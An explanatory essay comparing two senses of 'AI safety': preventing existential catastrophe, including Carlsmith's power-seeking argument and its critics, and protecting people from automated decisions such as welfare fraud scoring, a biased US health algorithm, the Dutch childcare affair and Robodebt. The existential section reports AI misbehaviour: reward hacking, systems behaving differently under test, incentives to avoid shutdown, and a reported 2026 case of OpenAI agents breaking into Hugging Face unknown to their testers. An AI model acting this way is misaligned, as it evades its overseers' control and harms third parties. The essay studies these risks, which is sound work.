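# Two Meanings of “AI Safety”: Preventing Existential Catastrophe and Protecting People Subject to Automated Decisions

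## Two meanings of “AI safety” and the terms needed to compare them

AI safety is a field of research and policy that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. People use the name for two quite different aims. Suppose two people say they work on AI safety. One advises a welfare agency that uses a program to flag claims that look fraudulent. She checks how often it flags claimants who have done nothing wrong, and what happens to their payments while an official investigates. The other studies whether a future AI system, far more capable than today's, could escape human control, and how anyone would find that out in time.

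The second researcher uses “AI safety” in the existential sense, to mean preventing AI from causing human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The adviser uses it in the affected-person sense, to mean protecting people from harm by AI systems in use, above all by automated decisions about them. Many writers call her work “near-term” safety.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus on what counts as AI safety research. They think the definition matters because a field's boundaries affect what its members read, which problems get priority and whom politicians consult as experts. They also observe that researchers often treat work on algorithmic bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal to AI safety, even when their own definitions of the field include it.

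### Basic terms

A harm is damage to someone's life, health, money, freedom or standing, such as a wrist broken in a fall. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a wet floor in a shop. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a wet floor is a greater risk on a busy Saturday than at night, when the shop is empty. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe safety engineers as identifying a system's hazards, estimating how likely each one is and then recommending ways to reduce the total risk.

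The simplest way to combine the probability of a harm with its size is to multiply them. A one-in-ten chance of losing £10 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £1,000 then count as equal, since each has an expected cost of £1. Someone who has only £1,000 would hardly see them as equal, because the second loss would leave her with nothing. A similar worry motivates the distinction between catastrophic and existential risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm from which humanity could still recover, such as a pandemic that kills a tenth of the world's population. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a drastic loss from which humanity could never recover.

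An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that an official makes by following the software's output in practice. A bank's program makes an automated decision when it refuses a loan, and so does a clerk who signs every refusal the program proposes. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, here the loan applicant. She usually neither buys nor uses the system. The bank chose the program and can switch to another if it works badly, while the applicant may not know it exists.

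A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks. The language model behind a chatbot, for example, can draft a letter, translate a recipe and correct a spreadsheet formula, whereas a spam filter only sorts mail. Developers call the most capable general-purpose models frontier models.

### How one term came to carry both meanings

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and a founding research director of AISI, the British government's AI institute, is a long-standing member of the community that works on existential risk. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026), he writes that the term “AI safety” caught on around 2015. He views its adoption as an attempt to make work on existential risk legitimate by broadening the field to include such things as keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

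The example he gives is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, a research agenda from a group at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Its subject is accidents: cases in which a designer had some objective in mind, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The agenda contains five problems, which the group illustrated with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

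- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot has to tell rubbish from lost property, and its owners cannot answer a question about every object.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
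- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

None of these requires a machine that could threaten humanity. Amodei and colleagues wrote that people can discuss accidents without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents (systems far more intelligent than people), and that invoking such scenarios can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They expected their work to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks.

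It is unclear whether this agenda covers the welfare claimant. The group listed fairness, privacy and transparency among several “related problems”; they supported such work but left it out of their own five. Yet a fraud program that stops innocent people's payments fits their definition of an accident, because nobody at the agency wanted that result. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) pairs three of the five problems with real-world cases and looks for difficulties that the 2016 framework does not adequately address.

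Researchers in those years also spoke of “short-term safety” and “long-term safety”. As Krueger remembers it, the short-term label covered both self-driving cars and AI ethics (the research community concerned with fairness, accountability and transparency), although the two fields had almost nothing to do with each other. Krueger objects to the label “long-term” because it presupposes that existential risk is far away.

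By 2020 some of those worried about extinction again wanted a separate term. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) distinguished “existential safety” from the safety of present-day systems, which they judged too limited to threaten humanity's existence. They added that fairness and accountability were “not often considered AI safety problems”, because many such problems pose no immediate and direct risk to anyone's body or property. Krueger now says that the new term became popular as a way to fight the dilution of “AI safety”, although that dilution had seemed strategically useful a few years earlier. Meanwhile “alignment”, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, became another common name for the technical work. According to Krueger, “AI safety” has since become shorthand for the existential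 sense again, while also covering a larger set of concerns.

This is Krueger's recollection, and the motive is his own interpretation. He was close to the events, since Amodei and colleagues thanked him for his feedback on their paper, but they gave precision as their reason for avoiding extreme scenarios and did not mention respectability. Andrew Critch had given a supporting account earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's 2020 interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. He recalled that people who cared about extinction had used “AI safety” as a “euphemism” for preventing it, at a time when computer scientists found it hard to discuss bad outcomes at all. As a result, he said, he often heard colleagues remark that the navigation of self-driving cars was not really AI safety. Critch is Krueger's co-author, however, so his account is not independent.

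Other researchers partly agree with this account. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) traces the field's early concerns to the mid-2000s and to worries about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) names Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky as the originators and credits the 2016 agenda with turning their philosophical concerns into technical problems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and claim that the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase “AI safety”.

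Older work in medicine is evidence against that last claim. John Fox, a British cognitive scientist, spent decades building expert systems, programs that apply the knowledge of human specialists to particular cases. In *Safe expert systems* (1990), he described growing concern about catastrophic errors by such systems in medicine and industrial process control, and reported calls to restrict unsupervised systems in safety-critical situations. He wrote that people must be able to establish the reasons for an error and that a skilled supervisor should be able to override the system where practical. Both safeguards would suit the welfare agency. Fox's message *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (2001) pointed readers to a book he wrote with Subrata Das on AI in hazardous applications.

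The exact phrase was also used before 2015, including for work like Fox's. In September 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation devoted to the dangers of very advanced AI, published an interview with him, *John Fox on AI safety* (2014). The interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, began by saying that Fox had spent many years studying “AI safety issues”, particularly in medicine. Fox spoke of a duty of care towards everyone whom poor engineering or misuse might affect, and he referred to the destruction of humanity as one worst-case scenario that MIRI had put forward. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017) credits Roman Yampolskiy with proposing “AI safety engineering” in 2013.

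Concern for the people whom a decision system might injure is at least as old as concern about extinction, so “safety” did not begin as a word about extinction that was later extended to patients and claimants. Krueger's account is still plausible in a narrower form, in which people worried about existential risk adopted a phrase around 2015 that others were already using, and its breadth helped them. The claim that they chose it for its breadth depends on the memory of two collaborators.

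*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, gathered up to November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning models that fail on faulty or unusual data. The review concluded that public discussion had narrowed to existential risk while the research remained broad. But its search terms included variants of “safe”, “robust” and “align”, which would have caught much work that was never described as AI safety. It also left out the online forums where the community around existential risk does much of its writing. The review is therefore good evidence that engineers work on many kinds of safety, but weaker evidence about what people mean by “AI safety”.

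### The complaint about reserving the word

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary*, object to using “safety” only for the risk of extinction. They argue that this implies that bias or discrimination by AI in policing is not a safety issue for the people it affects. For example, a man whom officers stop every week because a program keeps sending patrols to his street would have reason to feel unsafe. Reserving the word for extinction excludes his complaint by definition, before anyone considers its merits.

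Wang (2024) raises the objection in *Contesting AI Safety* by asking whom safety is for. He finds this question in a November 2023 speech by Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, at the British government's AI safety summit. When an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs, Harris asked, “is that not existential for her?” Wang suggests that talk of risk to all of humanity overlooks the individual person.

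The ordinary engineering meaning of safety, to which a defender of the narrow usage might appeal, fits many extinction scenarios no better than it fits years of unfair loan refusals. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch said that safety usually means minimising acute risks, where something happens at a particular place and time and causes harm. A car crash qualifies, but years of unfair loan refusals seem not to. Critch also pointed out that many ways of destroying the world would play out over years and would not resemble a car accident, and he concluded that existential safety has elements of ethics as well as of safety. If slow harm can count as a safety problem when it threatens everyone, slowness is no reason to exclude harm to loan applicants.

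People who work on preventing extinction still have a practical reason to want a separate name for it. "Existential safety" gives them one without taking the general word away from anyone else. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer to let "AI safety" cover the prevention of any kind of harm from AI. Either way, speakers who say which sense they mean avoid the implication that Bristow et al. object to.

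Choosing terms does not settle any of the substantive disputes. These include how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, how strong the case is that it might, how automated decisions harm the people they affect, and what would protect those people. It is also unclear whether the two aims differ mainly in timing, as “near-term” and “long-term” suggest, and whether the harms of today's systems could contribute to an existential catastrophe. Some critics believe that attention to extinction draws money and political effort away from present harms, and whether it does is partly an empirical question. Other disputes are about which of the two aims existing laws serve and whether principles for ethical and responsible AI should cover both.

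## AI safety as the prevention of existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) distinguishes three ways this could happen. Humanity could die out. Civilisation could collapse with no prospect of recovery, for example in a disaster that also ruins the environment, as Ord imagined in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books. Or civilisation could survive in a terrible form that people cannot change, which he calls an unrecoverable dystopia.

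Nick Bostrom had earlier classified risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims could recover. For a single person, he counted death, severe permanent brain injury and a life sentence in prison as terminal, because each takes away the kind of life the person hoped to lead. An existential risk threatens everyone with a loss of that kind.

The number of deaths therefore does not determine whether a catastrophe is existential. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down hospitals and power stations across a continent and two million people die. The survivors of this catastrophe can restore the power supply, and its effects may be gone in a century. Now suppose that AI systems take control of every army and factory, use the Earth for their own purposes and keep a small human population under permanent guard. Fewer people might die at first, but humanity would permanently lose control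 of its future.

Less extreme cases are harder to classify. If AI systems ruled forever but treated people kindly, this would not be an existential catastrophe under a definition based on extinction, but it might be under one based on lost potential. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses four broad approaches to the definition and finds many of the arguments for choosing between them far from conclusive.

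### The argument from misaligned AI

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote out the main argument as six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power over people would bring them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer such power.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use these systems.
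3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but still look worth using.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and cause great damage (he suggests more than $1 trillion).
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Each claim assumes the ones before it, so the probability that all six are true is the product of six conditional probabilities. If each claim were 60 per cent likely given its predecessors, the product would be 0.6⁶, or just under 5 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it would be about 26 per cent. Someone can therefore think every claim is more likely true than false, given the earlier ones, and still expect no catastrophe, and modest disagreements about the claims lead to large disagreements about the conclusion.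 Carlsmith's estimate, which he called highly unstable, was about 5 per cent in April 2021 and more than 10 per cent a year later.

### Whether AI could surpass people in the skills that give control

The human brain is unlikely to be the upper limit of ability in science, strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith notes that neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while a modern processor completes about two billion cycles a second, and that a computer can be larger than a brain.

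However, greater intelligence may not bring control. Carlsmith himself points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet have never controlled what happens to mice. Human dominance also depends on culture and technology accumulated over many generations. Other critics doubt the forecast itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites work questioning whether anyone could build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070. One camp described in Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* regards AI as a powerful but normal technology and rejects both utopian and dystopian accounts.

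Defenders of the argument reply that it does not depend on a machine being better than people at everything. A system that was exceptionally good at hacking and copying itself could spread widely even if it were mediocre at everything else. Critch and Krueger also think AI could conceivably cause human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence.

AI systems have quickly improved at some dangerous skills. The British institute AISI scored how feasible it was for AI systems to produce laboratory protocols involving toxic chemicals and dangerous pathogens. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, the scores for bacteriology and virology passed the institute's threshold of five out of ten during 2025, and bacteriology was close to nine by 2026. This trend makes the first premise more plausible, since designing a pathogen is one of the skills that could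 give a system power over people. But writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out in a laboratory, and the scores measure the help a human attacker might get, not whether a system makes plans of its own.

### Whether its goals would differ from ours

Designers cannot write down everything they care about, so they train a system on a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Thorstad, although a sceptic, gives examples of what can go wrong. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward. In another experiment, an agent learned to open chests with keys, but it also learned to pursue the keys themselves. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

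Thorstad accepts that such errors will continue, but he denies that they will be large enough to cause a catastrophe. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care so little about humanity, or so much about something else, that it would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment. He sees no sign of this in the experiments, many of which used very simple agents, and he thinks that language models understand instructions far better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons.

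Carlsmith had anticipated this reply. A capable system with bad goals would also understand what its testers wanted to hear, and would have a reason to say it until it had more freedom to act. GPT-4o's answer is fair evidence that crude misreadings of instructions are becoming rarer, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do when it can act as well as talk.

### Whether most goals give reasons to seek power

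A system told to keep a factory running will fail if someone switches the system off, and it will usually do better with more money and computers. Bostrom generalised this point in a claim known as instrumental convergence, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, such as survival and acquiring resources, because these aims help with a very wide range of final goals.

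Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make this precise in 2021 with a mathematical model that Thorstad examines in detail. An agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. The power that the agent has in state *s* is

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

V\* is the total reward from the best plan starting at *s*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with earlier ones. R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. E is an average over the rewards the agent might care about. Power is therefore how well the agent could expect to do from its present position, averaged over its possible goals.

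Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of distributing the rewards, states with more options have at least as much power as states with fewer. This matters for shutdown. Suppose a patient agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is "off", and each state carries a different reward. "Off" has the highest reward in only a quarter of the possible arrangements of those rewards. In the other three-quarters, the agent does better by staying on.

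Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is far from taking power over humanity, and that the theorem is only about options, which an agent might use for good ends such as saving the whales. He also argues that the counting is easy to manipulate. If the single “off” state is replaced with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever, the same theorem favours going there. If a sophisticated agent would see that all those states are alike, then counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour. Lastly, he argues that the goals that come from training are not random. Similarly, it is not by luck that a man prefers helping an old woman across the street to robbing her, even though there are many ways to harm her.

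He argues more generally that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it by every available means. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He says the argument has to show that a wide range of agents would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.

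This criticism is convincing against the theorem as a prediction about real systems. It is weaker against Carlsmith's version, which requires only that some systems seek power on that scale in a world where many companies and governments use them. A badly misaligned system might also lack the scruples that keep Thorstad out of the bank. But the claim that some systems will seek such power still needs evidence, and the usefulness of power does not provide it.

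### Whether people would fail to stop it

People usually stop buying dangerous products. Carlsmith notes that people would stop flying if engineers could not build planes that stayed in the air. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly. Carlsmith also quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that if AI improves gradually, people should notice its failures well before any of them is catastrophic.

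Carlsmith expects such early failures, which he calls warning shots, but doubts they would be enough. A developer who penalises a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that people can detect. As systems get better at predicting which attempts people will catch, visible failures could become rarer even as the danger increases. Competition also makes restraint harder. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees more intelligent than humans, which can design vaccines and win elections for whoever employs them. Even if everyone knew the chimpanzees might seize power, some people would hire them, and their rivals would feel pressure to do the same. His real-world example is climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments have still not solved the problem.

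### Whether the loss would be permanent

Carlsmith argues that capable AI systems would work to keep any power they gained, so people might not be able to take it back as they have from many human rulers. Unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, a system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers might resist every attempt to remove it.

Some philosophers deny that human disempowerment by AI would be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad cites Adam Bales, who distinguishes three senses of disempowerment and argues that many forms of it could fall well short of catastrophe. Others hold that a future without people would not be bad, since nobody suffers from never being born, or that our artificial successors might be wiser than we are. Carlsmith objects to losing power to systems that people have failed to control, though he does not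 assume that humans should always keep it. His objection is stronger if the systems kill or imprison people than if they take over peacefully and govern well.

### Why ordinary safety practice fits badly

Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and engineers changed the next plane. There is no such record for human extinction. Critch and Krueger use Laplace's law of succession, a simple rule of probability, to show how much we can infer from a record. If an event has occurred *k* times in *n* trials, the rule estimates its probability in the next trial as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries, so the estimated chance that it will do so in this one is 1/102, or about 1 per cent. There have been no trials for AI systems powerful enough to take control, so the rule gives 1/2, which reflects only the lack of evidence.

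An existential catastrophe would leave no chance to try again. Carlsmith writes that a bridge does not have to withstand a nuclear attack, but a laboratory storing a virus that could kill nearly everyone should. He thinks the most capable misaligned systems would call for a similar standard, and he finds the safety record of real high-security laboratories worrying.

Testing is also less reliable, because a system may behave differently during a test. Carlsmith describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from multiplying too fast. His program moved each mutant to a separate test environment, measured how quickly it copied itself and deleted the fast ones. The organisms survived by evolving to stop copying themselves in the test environment, although nothing in the simulation understood what a test was. *A Review of the Evidence for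 Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats such understanding as a separate premise, that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

The prospect of being sued for compensation normally gives companies a reason to be careful. After human extinction, no victims, courts or companies would remain. Preventing extinction also benefits everyone, regardless of who pays for it, so nobody gains much by paying for it alone. These difficulties apply to extinction itself, but people can still investigate smaller failures that come before it.

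### The break-in at Hugging Face

One such failure occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI software, during a test at the company. The researchers running the test did not know about the break-in, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) puts the number of agents at 700. Texas Public Radio reports that the agents also hacked OpenAI, and that other companies have disclosed incidents in which agents did things nobody had approved.

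The break-in supports the premise about goals, because the agents pursued an objective by means their developers did not want. It is also a real case of agents gaining access to other people's computers as a step towards another goal. The models behind those agents could presumably have explained why breaking into another company is wrong, so GPT-4o's reassuring answer to Thorstad looks less informative.

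According to the L.A. Times, the agents were trying to solve a problem, so the break-in is not evidence that they were seeking lasting power. Insider.gr reports that OpenAI and METR, an independent research group, later published details of how hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet, but internet access has many uses unrelated to controlling people. A month before the break-in, Thorstad wrote that no known failure of this kind came close to what the argument requires, and that remains true.

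The incident is evidence for both sides on whether people could stop a dangerous system. Oversight failed during the attack, but people then discovered it, published their findings and began to talk about slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publicly called for this in September. Garfinkel expected warning shots to work roughly this way. However, these agents left enough traces for investigators to reconstruct what they did, and a system that was better at hiding might not leave enough.

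### What experts estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, collected forecasts from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a probability of about 5 per cent to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median was the same in a 2016 survey in the series, before seven years of rapid progress in AI. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate the surveys' robustness because of misunderstandings. However, even a well-run survey only measures what researchers believe, and people who are skilled at building AI systems are not necessarily skilled at forecasting their effects on society.

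Estimates of the risk vary widely depending on who is asked. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions a forecasting tournament in which the estimated chance of extinction from AI this century was near 3 per cent. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk was 25 per cent, but their question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction before 2100. People who believe the danger is great are also more likely to work on it and to attend such a summit.

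Forecasts of dates also vary. Critch and Krueger report that the combined forecast in the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. Respondents from Asia expected this in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. Ten years later, the summit's attendees gave a median year of 2033 for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence. These dates are not forecasts of catastrophe, since a system could reach that level of ability and remain under control.

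Several prominent researchers gave much more urgent warnings in September 2026. The L.A. Times reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, said he saw a “meaningful risk” of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, called 10 per cent within a decade a not unreasonable estimate. He added that “nobody knows how to estimate it” (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). These are informed judgements, but there is no record of similar predictions to check them against.

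The sceptics have prominent supporters too. Texas Public Radio names Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, as a leading opponent of calls for a slowdown, and the investor Marc Andreessen has argued since 2023 that fears of existential risk are overblown. Both men profit from rapid development. Hubinger's employer does too, so his warning at least runs against its commercial interest. Thorstad's objections do not depend on anyone's motives and are the more serious challenge.

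Estimates of catastrophic risk are higher than estimates of extinction risk, and readers can easily confuse the two. IDM reports that a panel of 272 experts convened by MIT researchers judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The panel defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The financial threshold is about five times the direct cost of the 737 MAX crashes, and humanity could clearly recover from a loss of that size.

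In a more recent survey of AI researchers, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). A researcher could hold that view because she fears extinction, or because she worries about cyberattacks or unemployment.

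## AI safety as the protection of people subject to automated decisions

In the affected-person sense, AI safety mostly concerns systems that nobody expects to escape human control. A program that scores loan applications doesn't plan and may only do arithmetic, but a bad score can still deprive someone of a home. Buolamwini (2023), in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, calls people harmed in this way “excoded”. Her examples include a hospital triage system that leaves a patient without care, a filter that discards a job applicant's résumé, and screening software that keeps a tenant out of a flat. She writes that all her examples are real and that people who are already marginalised face the greatest risk. She does not say how often such harms occur, but official inquiries and a few studies by researchers with access to a system's data give a better idea of the scale.

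### From a fraud score to a stopped payment

Before the welfare agency's fraud program can assess anyone's claim for housing benefit, someone at the agency has to choose what it will predict. The agency wants to know who is committing fraud, but its files don't record that. They do record which claimants had to pay money back, so the developers use repayment as a proxy for fraud. A claimant who misread a form and returned £200 then counts as a fraudster, and the program may learn to flag people who struggle with forms.

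The files are also flawed because officials never chose at random whom to investigate. If they visited one district twice as often as the others, they will have found more fraud there even if fraud was equally common everywhere. A program trained on their files will give that district's residents higher scores. Removing addresses from the data may not help, because the name of a child's school can also reveal the district.

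Some claimants are unlike anyone else in the records. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes a model that predicted which IBM employees would resign. One employee in Australia had gone 17 years without a promotion, and no other record looked similar, so any prediction about that person depended on the model's built-in assumptions. The team had a human review such cases. Without a similar rule, a fraud program gives an unusual claimant a score that looks as precise as anyone else's.

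A manager then picks a cut-off score, say 80 out of 100, above which the agency acts. A lower cut-off catches more fraud but also accuses more innocent people. The manager may therefore settle a moral question about how many false accusations are acceptable for each fraudster caught without noticing it, for example by choosing the cut-off that gives investigators enough work.

An official is supposed to check each flagged claim, but she may have five minutes per file, no idea why the program flagged it, and a supervisor who will ask her to justify every claim she clears. People defer to software even without such pressure. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen job applicants. Participants who worked without AI chose candidates of different races at equal rates, but those who saw recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured one race favoured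 it too, up to 90 per cent of the time.

Finally the payment stops. If the letter says only that the claim is under review, the woman does not know that a program was involved or which fact to dispute. She can appeal, but an appeal that takes eight months is of little use when her rent is due next week. Any of the earlier mistakes might have done her no harm if someone had caught it before the payment stopped.

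### Why most of the people accused can be innocent

Even a program that looks accurate can accuse mostly innocent people when fraud is rare. Suppose the agency has 1,000,000 claimants, of whom 1 per cent commit fraud. The program catches 95 per cent of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 9,500 of the 10,000 guilty claimants and 49,500 of the 990,000 honest ones. The share of innocent people among those it flags is

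49,500 / (49,500 + 9,500) ≈ 0.84.

A flagged claimant is 16 per cent likely to be guilty, though an official who hears that the program is 95 per cent accurate might assume the figure is 95 per cent. The program is still 95 per cent accurate, because it is right about 950,000 of the million claimants. But a program that never flagged anybody would be right about 990,000, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well such a program works.

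Statisticians call the 1 per cent the base rate, meaning how common something is before anyone tests for it. Because honest claimants outnumber dishonest ones by 99 to 1, a program that wrongly flags a small share of honest claimants can flag more innocent people than fraudsters, even if it catches nearly every fraudster. To keep innocent people below half of those flagged, the program would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 1 per cent of honest claimants while still catching as many fraudsters.

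The harm depends on what officials do after the program flags a claimant. If they approve whatever it proposes, all 49,500 innocent claimants lose their payments. Even if they check the files well enough to clear nine in ten of these people, 4,950 still lose their payments.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The clearest evidence about proxies comes from American hospitals. Many run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing care and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need the extra care most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

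For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, outputs and target of one widely used algorithm. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. They found that Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, about 26 per cent more than the 3.8 among White patients with the same score.

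The algorithm did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The study suggests several reasons, including poverty, difficulty in getting to a clinic, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, an accurate forecast of cost understated how ill the Black patients were. The argument about misaligned AI involves the same problem with proxies.

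To estimate the size of the effect, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. That figure is probably too high a target for developers, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which no program has in advance. The team also trained new models. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-scoring group when the model predicted cost and 26.7 per cent when it predicted chronic illness. Both models performed reasonably well by ordinary measures, so a developer who checked only those would have had little reason to notice the difference.

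The doctors could have corrected the algorithm's selections but changed very little. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have given 26.9 per cent.

Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure. The study is strong evidence that the algorithm passed over sicker patients, but weaker evidence about how much worse those patients' health became, which the researchers did not measure directly.

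### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare allowance. According to an essay in TIME, the administration relied on risk profiles created with AI systems when it wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and demanded large repayments. Many families fell into poverty.

As part of this system, the administration used a machine-learning risk model that learned from earlier applications and selected new ones for officials to check. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and judged this discriminatory. The authority later fined the administration €2.75 million.

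But TIME's summary overstates the software's role. In one of the best-known groups of cases, investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped its customers' allowances, without needing a risk model to choose them. The administration also applied the law so strictly that a parent who could not prove a small part of her costs might have to repay a whole year's allowance. This made every false accusation far more expensive, however the administration had arrived at it.

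Appeals often failed as well, even when parents did everything the appeal system asked of them, because for years the judges accepted the same strict reading of the law. *Ongekend onrecht* (“Unprecedented injustice”), the report of a parliamentary inquiry published in December 2020, criticised the administrative courts and parliament as well as the tax administration. The government resigned the following month.

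### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government system that used no machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, as The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* explains, it compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with the annual income on their tax returns. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight.

The comparison used a rule called income averaging. For example, a man might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose his job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income while he is on them. His tax return shows A$26,000, which the rule spreads evenly over 26 fortnights, so he seems to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight in which he reported nothing. The rule works for people with steady wages, which people who need benefits for part of a year usually do not have.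 Catherine Holmes, who led the later inquiry, called averaging without other evidence “patently unreliable” in the preface that appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

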